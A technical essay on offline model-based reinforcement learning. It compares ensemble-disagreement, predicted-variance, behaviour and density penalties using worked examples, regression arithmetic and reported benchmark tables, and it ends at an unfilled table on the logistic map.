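The proof is short. The chosen policy's real return is at least its penalized score, which is at least π's score because the agent picked the policy with the highest score. The model can underestimate π's return by at most P(π), and the penalty subtracts another P(π), so π's score, and therefore the chosen policy's real return, is at most 2P(π) below π's real return.

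Suppose copying the data collector would earn 60 with a total penalty of 2, and a bolder policy would earn 90 with a total penalty of 10. The chosen policy is guaranteed to earn at least what either of these would earn minus twice its penalty. That is 56 for copying and 70 for the bolder policy, so the chosen policy earns at least 70. If the bolder policy's penalty were 30, its figure would drop to 30, and the guarantee would be the 56 from copying.

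The theory requires a large penalty weight. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, β has to be 99 when u is the largest error in the model's probabilities. An error of one percentage point would then subtract 0.99 from the reward at each step, which is nearly the maximum reward. Yu and colleagues instead tried weights of 1 and 5 on most datasets and reported whichever worked better. That is a reasonable way to find out what a method can do, but an engineer who can't test policies in the real environment can't choose a weight this way.

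### What MOPO penalized

The standard version of MOPO penalizes the largest variance that any of its networks predicts around its own average. This doesn't measure disagreement among the networks, although people often cite MOPO as an example of a disagreement penalty. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) calls this penalty "max aleatoric", since a predicted variance is meant to capture randomness in outcomes.

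MOPO's penalty can differ greatly from the disagreement among models. If five networks all predict that a block will slide 4 centimetres, give or take 3, they don't disagree at all, but MOPO's penalty is high. If they predict 2, 3, 4, 5 and 9 centimetres, each give or take 0.1, their disagreement is about 2.4 centimetres, but MOPO's penalty is low. Yu and colleagues wanted an estimate that covers both randomness and lack of data.

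They also tested a real disagreement penalty, equal to the largest distance between any one network's mean prediction and the average of all five networks' predictions. The table shows the returns on two D4RL datasets with mixed skill levels. The last row uses the model's true error as the penalty, which they could compute for one of the simulators.

| Penalty | Half-cheetah | Walker |
|---|---|---|
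| Largest predicted variance | 6,406 | 1,916 |
| Disagreement | 6,449 | 1,924 |
| None | 6,409 | 1,421 |
| True model error | 6,984 | not available |

Penalizing model disagreement and penalizing predicted variance performed about equally well. On the half-cheetah, neither did better than no penalty, though penalizing the true error did. On the walker, both did better than no penalty, but returns varied by several hundred between runs. On two other tasks, which required the agent to leave the training data, penalizing predicted variance did somewhat better than penalizing disagreement.

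One likely reason for the tie is that these simulators are deterministic. With no randomness to capture, the predicted variance mostly reflects how badly the network fits the data. I would not expect the tie to hold in a noisy environment.

Suh and colleagues compared score-guided planning with MOPO, but the MOPO scores they used came from its predicted-variance version, so those scores are probably weak evidence about penalizing disagreement.

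### MOReL and the HALT state

MOReL, by Kidambi and colleagues, uses disagreement to decide when to penalize a rollout. It adds an imaginary state called HALT to the world model. A rollout that takes an unknown step enters HALT, never leaves, and collects a fixed penalty at every step. In practice, a step counts as unknown if the largest gap between any two models' predictions exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 centimetre. If the models predict that a block will slide 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1 centimetres, the largest gap is 0.2 centimetres and the rollout continues. If they predict 2, 4 and 9 centimetres, the largest gap is 7 centimetres and the rollout enters HALT.

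The guarantee for MOReL depends on how soon the best policy would need an unknown step. Let R be the largest possible reward or cost at each step, γ the discount factor, and T the number of steps before the best policy first does something unknown. If the model is perfect in known territory and the planner finds the best plan, the agent loses at most

2R / (1 − γ) × γᵀ

compared with the best policy. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, no policy can be more than 200 worse than another. If the best policy needs an unknown step after 10 steps, the bound is 181, which is hardly a guarantee. If it needs one only after 500 steps, the bound is about 1.3. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method that learns only from a fixed log can do much better.

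Model errors in the known region weaken the bound. At the same discount factor, the bound grows by 39,600 times the largest error the detector allows, so it is informative only if the detector guarantees that the model's probabilities are accurate to within about half a percentage point. A threshold on the gap between four networks' predictions does not guarantee that accuracy.

Kidambi and colleagues compared MOReL with BCQ, BRAC and BEAR, three methods that constrain the agent to past behaviour, on 20 datasets from four simulated robots. MOReL had the highest average return on 12 of them. It led on all ten datasets for the ant and the hopper, on two of the five for the walker and on none for the half-cheetah. The scores for the other three methods came from an earlier paper.

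Part of this lead may come from simply having a world model, since the same kind of planner without HALT already did about as well as BCQ and BEAR. But on three of the robots, that planner's performance could fall after a few hundred rounds of training, which suggests that it had begun to exploit the model. With HALT, performance improved more steadily, and returns in the modified model never rose much above real returns. MOReL can also start its search from an imitation of the data collector, so it isn't always a pure alternative to staying near the data.

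### Behaviour penalties as worst-case uncertainty

Buckman and colleagues make a more general argument against behaviour penalties by comparing two families of algorithms. *Uncertainty-aware* algorithms subtract an estimate of how large the error in an action's estimated value could be, given the data. *Proximal* algorithms subtract a penalty for choosing actions in different proportions than the data collector did. They argue that proximal algorithms are uncertainty-aware algorithms with a needlessly bad estimate of that error.

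An uncertainty estimate is valid, in their sense, if it is very likely to be at least as large as the true error for every state and action. One valid estimate, the constant 1/(1 − γ), requires no data. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy's total discounted reward lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so a value estimate in that range can't be off by more than 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, the maximum error is 100.

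1. Split the uncertainty about a policy's value into the uncertainty about the data collector's policy, and the change in uncertainty that comes from choosing different actions.
2. Drop the collector's part. It is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which one scores highest.
3. In the remaining part, assume the maximum error for every action, and treat every change in the action probabilities as extra uncertainty, even a change towards actions that the data cover well.
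4. The result is the difference between the policy's action probabilities and the collector's, multiplied by 1/(1 − γ)² and added up over the states that the policy visits. This is a behaviour penalty.

Step 3 introduces all the slack, so replacing the maximum error with any tighter valid estimate gives a guarantee that is at least as good. Buckman and colleagues also derive a version that compares how often two policies visit each state, so the argument covers some density penalties too.

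The worst-case penalty is so large that there is much to gain by improving on it. With γ = 0.99, moving one percent of the probability from one action to another incurs a penalty of 0.01 × 10,000 = 100, which equals the highest return a policy could achieve. Buckman and colleagues point out that a proximal algorithm just imitates the collector unless its weight α is below 1 − γ, which is 0.01 here.

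An uncertainty-aware algorithm can use its full penalty (α = 1) and still improve on the collector. For any policy, the algorithm's loss is then at most that policy's shortfall plus twice the uncertainty about its value. The bound is therefore small if the data cover at least one good policy well. With a smaller α, the bound also includes (1 − α) times the largest uncertainty about any policy, which is usually huge.

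The quality of the collector also matters less. If a log contains a few expert trajectories among a vast number of random actions, imitating the whole log mostly reproduces the random actions. An uncertainty-aware algorithm can still follow the experts, because the random data doesn't make the expert trajectories less informative.

### What happens as the log grows

Suppose a robot can push a block on its side or on its corner, and earns 1 for each success. In the log, 500 of 1,000 side pushes and 7 of 10 corner pushes succeeded. An uncertainty penalty of two standard errors subtracts about 0.29 from the corner's average and 0.03 from the side's. A behaviour penalty of 0.1 times the negative natural log of each action's share of the pushes subtracts about 0.46 from the corner's average and 0.001 from the side's.

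If the log were 100 times larger and the success rates stayed the same, only the uncertainty penalty would shrink, as in the earlier counting example. Here it would shrink tenfold.

| Corner and side pushes | Corner, uncertainty penalty | Side, uncertainty penalty | Corner, behaviour penalty | Side, behaviour penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 1,000 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 and 100,000 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

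With the uncertainty penalty, the robot pushes the side when it has ten corner examples and the corner when it has a thousand. With the behaviour penalty, it pushes the side in both cases. Lowering the behaviour penalty's weight doesn't help, because at any weight below about 0.043 the robot pushes the corner even with only ten examples.

Buckman and colleagues argue that a principled schedule for shrinking the weight as the log grows would need an uncertainty estimate, and that an algorithm with one might as well use it directly. Choosing the weight by trial and error would mean running policies in the real environment, which is not allowed in this problem.

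The argument is weaker against penalties on distance. As a log grows, new examples fill the gaps and the distance to the nearest example shrinks, though it can shrink slowly. If the examples are spread evenly, 100 times more data makes the typical gap ten times smaller in two dimensions, but only about 1.6 times smaller in ten dimensions.

### Experiments with grids and games

Buckman and colleagues tested their predictions in a grid of 64 squares. The agent could move in four directions, but a fifth of the time it moved at random, and the chance of a reward depended on the square and the move. They compared imitation, a planner that treated the data as accurate, a proximal algorithm and an uncertainty-aware one, and averaged the results over 1,000 trials.

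In one experiment, each log had 2,000 transitions, and the collector ranged from random to optimal. In the other, the collector mixed optimal and random moves equally, and the log grew from 1 transition to 200,000. The results matched the theory. The uncertainty-aware algorithm did best and approached the optimum as the log grew. The planner that ignored uncertainty also approached the optimum, but needed much better coverage. The proximal algorithm did somewhat better than imitation and then stopped improving.

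In these experiments, the uncertainty estimate for a pair with n examples was proportional to 1/√n, capped at the worst-case maximum. For the estimate to be valid with 95% probability in a grid this size, it must be about 68% of the maximum error with 10 examples, 6.8% with 1,000 and 0.68% with 100,000. With four examples or fewer, it equals the maximum. These results support penalizing uncertainty when you can measure it well, but the experiments didn't use ensembles.

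The other tests used neural networks and four games from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, with 500,000 transitions per log. Buckman and colleagues ran only the proximal algorithm in these tests, because they had no valid uncertainty estimate for a neural network. It copied good collectors and improved somewhat on more exploratory ones. But in Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, it barely improved on imitation, while the planner with no penalty came close to optimal play when the collector mixed good and random moves. The behaviour penalty therefore limited the agent in Freeway, but nobody had tested whether a disagreement penalty would have done better.

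### The missing uncertainty estimate

The argument depends on a valid estimate that is tighter than the maximum. Counting provides one for a small grid but not for a neural network, because training a network on one state also changes its predictions for others. In 2020, Buckman and colleagues wrote that the maximum was the only valid estimate anyone could compute for neural networks. They classed MOPO and MOReL as uncertainty-aware, but thought ensembles had little theoretical justification.

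An estimate that is usually right isn't enough for the proof. Suppose the model rates 1,000 bad plans as excellent, and the ensemble members disagree strongly about 990 of them. The planner will still tend to choose one of the other ten, because those now have the highest scores. Lu and colleagues found that disagreement rises with prediction error, but this correlation doesn't rule out such a failure.

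Behaviour penalties have the same problem in practice. At full strength, the guarantee holds, but the agent just imitates the data. Engineers use much smaller weights so that the agent can improve on the data, and the guarantee no longer holds. With neural networks, both penalties are therefore heuristics, and the theorem doesn't determine which works better.

### What became of the prediction

Buckman and colleagues advised researchers not to focus on proximal algorithms, and predicted that better uncertainty estimates for neural networks would make these algorithms obsolete. This hasn't happened. *Diffusion Policy with Behavioral Advantage Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists keeping the policy close to past behaviour as one of the field's two main strategies. The other is to correct the estimated values of actions, for example by lowering the estimates for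 actions that are uncertain or missing from the data.

The best direct evidence comes from *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025), which reimplemented many of the standard algorithms and gave each the same limited number of trial runs for choosing its settings. The two strongest were ReBRAC, which penalizes departures from recorded actions, and IQL, which imitates recorded actions but gives more weight to those with high estimated values. Each ranked first on about half of the nine datasets for at least some number of trial runs. On every dataset that didn't involve locomotion, MOPO, MOReL and COMBO, another method with a world model, ranked sixth or lower out of ten and never beat plain imitation.

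This is a poor result for the methods that Buckman and colleagues expected to win, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalties. ReBRAC and IQL have no world model, and researchers had originally tuned MOPO and MOReL for locomotion. Jackson and colleagues also suspected that the way these methods train their policies hurt their performance. They combined MOPO's world model with ReBRAC's policy training, including its behaviour penalty. The combination beat the other methods with world models on six of the nine datasets and tied with MOPO on the other three.

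Much larger systems also use behaviour penalties. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained an agent called Dreamer 4 to obtain diamonds in Minecraft using only recorded play, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The agent first learned to imitate the recordings and then practised inside a world model. During practice, a penalty with a weight of 0.3 kept it close to a frozen copy of the imitating policy. A practical reason to prefer a behaviour penalty here is that a disagreement penalty would have required several versions of a large video model, or at least of part of it.

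Ensemble penalties are also still in use. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) used one to train policies for real robots, with an ensemble of five models and six million recorded transitions. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps MOReL's idea of ending rollouts at unreliable steps, but it detects those steps differently and gives zero reward afterwards instead of a large penalty.

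Some researchers now question whether an agent should be penalized for uncertainty at all. In the slot-machine test, a large enough disagreement penalty made the agent always choose the recorded arm, however good the other one was. The penalty could shrink only with new data, which the agent never collected. An agent without the penalty briefly tried the other arm when it was deployed, then kept to the better one. It earned slightly less than the penalized agent if the other arm was worse and much more if it was better. The full method, NEUBAY, uses disagreement only to decide where to stop an imagined rollout. Stopping this way incurs no penalty, unlike ending in HALT, and an estimate of future rewards replaces the missing steps. Across 33 datasets, NEUBAY did about as well as the leading cautious methods. But trying the unknown arm is acceptable only if a bad result would be tolerable.

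Other recent work combines the two approaches. *Conservative Query and Adaptive Regularization for Offline RL Under Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) pulls the policy towards the data more strongly when its chosen action seems out-of-distribution, and less strongly when it doesn't. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) keeps ReBRAC's behaviour penalty and adds a measure of disagreement among critics, networks that estimate how much reward will follow an action. It measures how much they disagree about the improvement of the policy's action over the recorded one. If three critics value the policy's action at 10, 12 and 14 and the recorded action at 8, 10 and 12, they disagree about both values but agree that the improvement is 2, so the measured uncertainty is zero and the policy can pursue the improvement at full strength. If they estimate the improvement at −4, 2 and 8, the average is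 still 2, but the method pursues it more cautiously.

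## Rare states that the model predicts well

A model can predict a state correctly even when it has very little data there. A familiarity penalty keeps the agent away from such a state, but a disagreement penalty lets the agent in, because the models learned the same rule elsewhere and all make the same prediction. The far edge of the table in the block-pushing example may be such a state. A regression small enough to work by hand shows when to trust the models' agreement.

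### A gap between two clusters

Suppose a log holds 50 measurements at x = −1 and 50 at x = +1, each with random noise of variance 1, and you fit a straight line. The best line passes through the average of each cluster, and each average has a variance of 1/50, or 0.02. At x = 0, the line's height is the mean of the two averages, so its variance is 0.01. At x = 3, the height is twice the right-hand average minus the left-hand one, so its variance is 4 × 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.10. In general,

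variance of the line at x = (1 + x²) / 100

| x | Distance to nearest data | Variance of the line | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| −1 or +1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

Lines fitted to random resamples of the log would differ by about these amounts. A planner that penalizes disagreement therefore treats the model's prediction at x = 0 as the most reliable, even though the log has no data there. That is correct if the true relationship is a straight line. A planner that penalizes distance from the data avoids x = 0 even in that case, and Suh and colleagues concede that their penalty discourages such predictions by design.

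*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, states the usual rule that model uncertainty rises where data are sparse. The regression is an exception because both clusters help determine the line's height in the middle.

Now suppose the true curve has a bump of height 3 around x = 0, narrow enough to miss both clusters. The log doesn't change, so neither do the fitted lines. At x = 0, every line is about 3 too low, but the lines differ by only about 0.1. With 100 times more data at the same two places, they would differ by 0.01 and still be about 3 too low.

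The mismatch between the true process and the model's equations is called misspecification. Ensemble disagreement can't reveal it here, because every model in the ensemble is a straight line. Agreement is a good reason to enter a gap in the training data only if the models could represent the true process there.

A more flexible model doesn't resolve this, because the extra disagreement depends on the designer's choice of starting values and not on the log. Suppose each model adds a term c(x² − 1) to its line. This term is zero at both clusters, so every value of c fits the log equally well, and training leaves c at its starting value. If the starting values have a standard deviation of 1, the term spreads the predictions by about 1 at x = 0 and 8 at x = 3. If c starts at zero in every model, the term adds no spread.

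### Errors that the models share

A few examples inside the bump may not be enough to make the models disagree. Suppose the log also has ten measurements at x = 0, averaging 3 above the old line. The new line rises by only about 0.27, so it is still wrong by about 2.7 there, while lines fitted to resamples differ by about 0.13. The misfit instead raises the noise estimate from 1 to about 1.7.

*Position* (2025) reports a similar pattern in ensembles of neural networks. In an example with almost no real noise, systematic error inflated the estimated noise, while the estimated epistemic uncertainty stayed low. This somewhat supports MOPO's penalty on predicted variance, which can detect such error, but only where the log contains examples of it.

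*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) measures how much error is not revealed by disagreement between models. It pools the predictions of several language models and compares the pool with its members. The pool's error is lower than the average member's by an amount equal to the members' average divergence from the pool. Disagreement can therefore reveal this difference, but not the avoidable error that remains in the pool's predictions.

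The error that disagreement reveals and the error it misses both shrink as models grow. In one family of models trained on web text, fitted curves imply that a tenfold increase in size cuts the revealed part by about 31% and the missed part by about 42%, so disagreement captures a growing share of the error in larger models. These figures are averages over ordinary text, though, and a planner's search leads it to places where its model is unusually wrong.

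Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also found that models disagree less when they share more of their training before branching off. This matters for world models because the least compute-intensive way to build an ensemble of large video models is to fine-tune copies of one. Those copies may agree in a rare state only because the original model had a mistake that they all kept.

### Tasks that the data collector never attempted

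Yu and colleagues built two tests in which a good plan has to go beyond the logged data. They trained a simulated cheetah and a four-legged ant to run forwards, and logged the million steps of each training run. Then they changed the recorded rewards. The cheetah earned a large bonus for raising its body, so it had to jump, and the ant had to run at 30 degrees to its original direction.

The table compares the average returns of MOPO and two behaviour constraints, BEAR and BRAC. For BRAC, it shows the better of two versions on each task.

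| Method | Cheetah, jumping | Ant, 30 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Average run in the log | −1,023 | 867 |
| Best run in the log | 1,809 | 2,312 |
| BEAR | 17 | 1,658 |
| BRAC | 1,070 | 2,333 |
| MOPO, predicted variance | 4,017 | 2,531 |
| MOPO, disagreement | 3,577 | 2,256 |
| MOPO, no penalty | −981 | 19 |

The cheetah's result is strong evidence that leaving the data can improve returns. Both versions of MOPO with a penalty achieved about twice the return of the best run in the log, and neither behaviour constraint came close to that run's return. The penalty also mattered, since without one the returns varied widely, with a standard deviation of 5,625.

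The ant's result is weaker. MOPO's return was about 200 higher than BRAC's, but each method's returns had a standard deviation of nearly 140, and the version that penalized disagreement did slightly worse than the best logged run. BEAR and BRAC also had no world model, so even the cheetah's result doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. A fairer test would use the same world model with a familiarity penalty.

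MOPO's success depended on how far the new task was from the logged behavior. When Yu and colleagues turned the ant's target direction to 45 degrees, MOPO scored an average of 2,571, compared with 3,169 for the best logged run. It averaged 841 against 1,954 at 60 degrees, and −503 against 839 at 90 degrees. The logs were also unusually varied because they included everything the cheetah and the ant had tried while learning to run. The model would probably have learned less about jumping from a log of polished running.

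### Between the data and beyond them

In the regression, x = 0 lies between the clusters and x = 3 lies beyond them. Li, Zhan and colleagues (2022) treat this distinction as the one that matters in *When Data Geometry Meets Deep Function*. They draw it using the convex hull of the data, the set of all weighted averages of recorded points with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Here the hull is the interval from −1 to 1.

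They studied networks that estimate the future reward after an action, so their results are only indirect evidence about world models. In a small test, an agent walked along a line and earned more reward towards one end. They trained networks on logs of 200 steps that covered different parts of the line and of the range of actions. Errors tended to be low inside or just outside the hull of the training data, and larger further away.

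Li and colleagues also prove, under idealized assumptions about how networks train, that a network's estimates at a new point and at the nearest recorded point can differ by at most an amount that grows with the distance between the points. That distance is limited inside the hull. But the theorem doesn't limit how much the true value changes between the points. A straight line that passes under the bump is wrong because it changes too little.

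The DOGE method learns the average distance from a possible action to the actions recorded in similar states. It limits the agent to actions whose average distance is no greater than a typical value for recorded actions. If the log contains the actions −1 and +1 equally often, those two actions and every action between them have an average distance of 1, while the action 3 has an average distance of 3. The agent may therefore take the unrecorded action 0, but not 3. DOGE is still a familiarity method, but it is less strict than one that penalizes distance to the nearest example.

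To test it, they used mazes that a simulated ant has to cross. They removed about a tenth of the log, all of it from two stretches of the route to the goal. They compared DOGE with IQL and with CQL, which lowers the estimated value of unrecorded actions. The table gives scores with the full log and with the data removed.

| Maze and log | DOGE, full | DOGE, gaps | CQL, full | CQL, gaps | IQL, full | IQL, gaps |
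|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, play | 80.6 | 33.2 | 65.2 | 10.7 | 70.4 | 10.2 |
| Medium, diverse | 77.6 | 40.2 | 54.0 | 8.5 | 74.6 | 7.6 |
| Large, play | 48.2 | 22.4 | 18.8 | 0 | 43.5 | 1.0 |
| Large, diverse | 36.4 | 14.6 | 31.6 | 0 | 45.6 | 5.2 |

With the gaps present, DOGE lost between 48% and 60% of its score, while the other two lost between 84% and 100%. DOGE was still unreliable, with standard deviations of 11 to 33 points between runs. Two methods that use ensembles of value networks to measure uncertainty scored zero on these mazes even with the full log. So an ensemble is neither necessary nor sufficient for an agent to cross a gap.

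Yao, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and its Neighborhood*, extend the idea slightly beyond the hull. They estimate the value of an unrecorded action by smoothing it with the values of recorded actions nearby. This also works only if the true value has no abrupt changes.

The hull becomes less useful as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose the states are images of 32 by 32 independent random pixels, and the log holds 1,000 of them. A new image can lie inside the hull only if each of its pixels falls between the lowest and highest recorded values for that pixel. The chance of this is 999/1,001 for one pixel but only about 13% for all 1,024, and an image that meets this condition can still lie outside the hull. Real images are far less random, so the hull might work better on compressed descriptions of them.

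### Newer tests

A disagreement penalty can also keep the agent too close to the data if its weight is large. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* tested this by adding such a penalty to NEUBAY, which normally has none. On twelve D4RL datasets, the average score was 80.1 without a penalty and 80.4 with a weight of 0.2, but fell to 73.1 with a weight of 1 and 57.4 with a weight of 5.

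The averages hide large differences between datasets. Heavy penalties significantly lowered scores on six of eight datasets with poor behaviour, but adding a penalty raised the score on one hopper dataset from 54.2 to 105.8. Without a penalty, NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets with poor behaviour, and on 5 of 7 with mediocre behaviour but moderately broad coverage. It was among the best on only 3 of 15 datasets with mediocre behaviour and narrow coverage. Letting the agent stray from the training data seems to help most when the data is varied or the recorded behaviour is poor, which fits MOPO's results on the jumping cheetah.

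In *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization*, Tumay, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a density penalty improves results when a method already has a disagreement penalty. They took D4RL logs that mixed skilled and mediocre behaviour and removed 22% to 27.5% of the examples from a region they had marked as unsafe. They added density penalties to a method with no penalty and to MOBILE, which penalizes disagreement among world models. The table gives the best result from five kinds of density model.

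| Robot | No penalty | Density | Disagreement | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 63.7 | 89.9 | 104.0 | 106.0 |
| Hopper | 4.8 | 14.1 | 95.2 | 113.0 |
| Walker | 3.2 | 10.1 | 116.0 | 118.0 |

Most of the performance came from the disagreement penalty. Adding the density penalty raised the score by at most 17.8 points, on the hopper, but MOBILE's three runs there had a standard deviation of 24.5, so a single bad run could account for the difference. The choice of density model also mattered, since one of the five cut MOBILE's score on the walker from 116.0 to 49.2.

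The test provides little evidence about rare states worth visiting, because a good policy should avoid the thinned-out region anyway. The guarantee that Tumay and colleagues prove has a similar limitation. It assumes that the model's error is at most a constant times the density penalty, plus a small remainder. This assumption can hold at x = 0 in the original regression even if the penalty there is far larger than the error.

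### Recovery manoeuvres

Avoiding rare states does harm when the agent has to pass through them to reach safety. Suppose that in a log of 100,000 driving steps, the car is skidding in 20. The driver braked in 15 of these and spun, and steered into the skid in the other 5 and recovered. If the penalty is the negative natural log of each state-action pair's share of the data, it is about 8.8 for braking and 9.9 for steering. If recovering earns 1 more in reward than spinning and the penalty's weight, β, is 1, the planner brakes because the 1.1 difference in penalty outweighs the extra reward. This happens even if its model predicts both outcomes perfectly. A strict limit on density might rule out both actions and leave the planner with none to choose.

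A disagreement penalty lets the planner steer into the skid if the models' predictions agree. But as with the bump, the models may all be wrong in the same way, and here the mistake could cause a crash. The sideways force on a tyre grows almost in proportion to its slip angle at first, then levels off and falls. Models trained only on gentle driving may all extend the proportional rule and predict grip that the tyre doesn't have.

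Tumay and colleagues also studied patients on heart pumps, for whom the agent has to lower the pump's support as the heart recovers. The log contains few patients who received too little support and stayed unstable. In a simulation, a method that limits the agent to familiar states and actions kept patients the most stable but did little to wean them off the pump. The highest weaning score came from a method with a different kind of density penalty, so familiarity signals don't always prevent weaning. Whether they do can depend on how a method measures density and how strictly it applies that measure.

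An agent can also aim for a familiar state even if some steps on the way are unfamiliar. In *RAD* (2025), the agent retrieves a good state from the log and steers towards it. In one test, the agent learned from logs of fairly competent behaviour but started in states taken from logs of random behaviour. It handled severe shifts of this kind better than competing methods. Sun and Song's robot similarly returned to expert states. Collecting some failures and recoveries in advance also helps under either penalty, because it makes dangerous states less rare in the data.

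### How much a few examples can show

People who favour familiarity penalties reply that a few examples can't show that the model is right in a rare state. In the regression, the average of four measurements at x = 0 has a standard error of 0.5, which is small enough to reveal a bump of height 3, but a bump of height 0.5 could easily go unnoticed. Measuring the height there to within 0.1 (two standard errors) takes 400 measurements.

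Rare failures are hard to rule out. Suppose the log holds 24 pushes near the edge of the table and the block never fell. At 95% confidence, the chance of falling could still be as high as about 12% per push. Ruling out a 1% chance at the same confidence would take 299 pushes without a fall. An ensemble doesn't remove this problem, because its models may all learn from the same 24 pushes that the edge is safe.

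The reply is right about what the local examples prove, but a model can also learn from examples elsewhere. If friction is the same everywhere, the robot can learn about the edge from thousands of pushes in the middle. A penalty that ignores those pushes treats the edge as nearly unknown, which is the needless pessimism that Buckman and colleagues criticize. Agreement among the models can't establish whether friction really is the same, because that depends on the table itself.

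Engineers can test the assumption by leaving a whole region out of the training data and checking whether the models' errors there are as small as their disagreement would indicate. This test doesn't work for the original regression, because a straight line can always fit two clusters. With the block-pushing log, an engineer could leave out the pushes from one strip of the table, train the models on the rest, and compare their predictions with the pushes left out. Good predictions would make trusting the models near the edge more reasonable, but they couldn't rule out something that happens only there, such as the block tipping over the edge.

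## Well-covered states with random or chaotic outcomes

A robot can have thousands of examples of a situation in its log and still be unable to predict what will happen next. For example, the log contains many nudges on the block's corner, but the block sometimes goes left and sometimes right. The outcome may be random given everything the robot can sense, or it may follow exactly from the starting conditions but depend on differences too small for the model to get right. Randomness and this kind of sensitivity affect ensemble disagreement differently, though people often treat them as the same problem.

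### Random outcomes

Suppose the log has 10,000 nudges at one corner, the block fell off the table in 500 of them, and nothing the robot can sense distinguishes those nudges from the rest. Each model learns that the chance of a fall is 5%, with a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, so the models agree and the disagreement penalty is small. The familiarity penalty is also small, because the nudge is common in the log. If a nudge earns a reward of 2 and a fall subtracts 20, the nudge earns 1 on average. A planner that maximizes average reward will choose it over a safe push that earns 0.8, and the block will fall about one time in twenty. The models' predictions are accurate, but whether the nudge is a good choice depends on how much the robot's owner minds an occasional fall, which neither penalty measures.

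It's worse if the models predict only a single next state. A network trained to minimize squared error learns to predict the average outcome. If the block goes 10 centimetres left or 10 centimetres right equally often, the average is straight ahead, where the block never goes. A planner whose target is straight ahead will choose this nudge and miss every time. The planner is exploiting a model error even though the data cover this state well and all the models agree.

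Networks that also predict a variance, like MOPO's, only partly fix this. A bell curve fitted to these outcomes has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, so a penalty on predicted variance would be large. But the curve implies about a 16% chance that the block stops within 2 centimetres of the target, when the true chance is zero.

### The noisy-television problem

Much of the evidence about noise and disagreement comes from research on exploration. A curious agent earns a reward for reaching situations that its model predicts badly, so that it collects data to improve the model. In the noisy-television problem, the agent finds a television that shows random images. Its predictions never become accurate, so it may keep watching forever. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) distinguishes a television that is already on from one that the agent can switch on with a remote control.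 These tests are relevant to cautious planners because a signal that attracts a curious agent to noise would make a cautious planner avoid it.

In *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019) addressed this problem by rewarding the agent for disagreement among models instead of for prediction error. As with the fair coin, more data doesn't make the television's next frame predictable, but it brings the models' predictions closer to the same average. The prediction error therefore stays high while the disagreement shrinks toward zero.

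They tested this on pairs of handwritten digits, where a 0 was always followed by another 0, and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. The reward for prediction error stayed higher for the 1s, while disagreement among five models fell almost to zero for both digits. In a simulated maze with a television and a remote control, an agent that sought disagreement did better than one that sought prediction error. Without the television, the two did about equally well.

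Disagreement doesn't always disappear in practice. In *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022) gave agents an extra action that produced noise. In small grid worlds, an agent that sought disagreement still explored well. In the video games Mario and Space Invaders, the action replaced the next frame with random photographs, and the disagreement-seeking agent did much worse than one that predicted the noise directly. In Mario, it did worse still when the frames contained random pixels. Mavor-Parker and colleagues suggest that ensembles fail when the source of noise has many new states. One likely reason is that each random frame is also an input to the next prediction, so the models must keep predicting from images unlike any they have seen.

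Familiarity signals work less well on noisy images. Random network distillation trains one network to copy another's outputs in the states the agent visits, and treats a large copying error as a sign of novelty. An agent that sought this kind of novelty explored poorly even in the noisy grid worlds. Distance between images has the same problem. If images have 32 by 32 independent random pixels, increasing the log from 10,000 images to a million brings the nearest logged image only about 2% closer to a new one, so a robot's view of the television could still count as unfamiliar after a million images.

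Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, found a similar pattern in agents that plan with compressed codes. On three noisy grid-world tasks, only two of the seven methods kept succeeding: their own and the plain disagreement reward from *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020). Both relied purely on disagreement, and the other five methods dropped to almost no successes. Although they argue that disagreement is immune to noise by construction, the plain version explored less of a maze for a simulated four-legged ant when they added noise. Disagreement is immune only if the models have enough data to converge, and an agent with a fixed log can't collect more.

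Ensemble disagreement should eventually fall in well-covered states, even when their outcomes are random, but a separate estimate of randomness can still flag those states. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (2021), an earlier version of the work by Mavor-Parker and colleagues, compared the two signals on inputs along a line, where outputs followed a smooth curve in one region and were random in another. As data accumulated, ensemble disagreement fell in both regions, while a network's predicted variance fell in the smooth region but stayed high in the random one. These variance estimates can be unreliable far from the data, so they don't replace a penalty for lack of knowledge.

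### Chaos without randomness

A system can also be unpredictable without being random. The logistic map is a simple equation, often used as a model of a population that grows until it runs short of food:

x′ = r x (1 − x)

Here x is the population as a share of its maximum, x′ is its value one step later, and r sets the growth rate. Suppose two models have learned this equation almost perfectly, one with r = 4 and the other with r = 3.999999. From the same x, their predictions for the next step differ by at most 0.00000025. The table shows what happens if each model starts at 0.3 and uses each prediction as its next input.

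| Step | Model with r = 4 | Model with r = 3.999999 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
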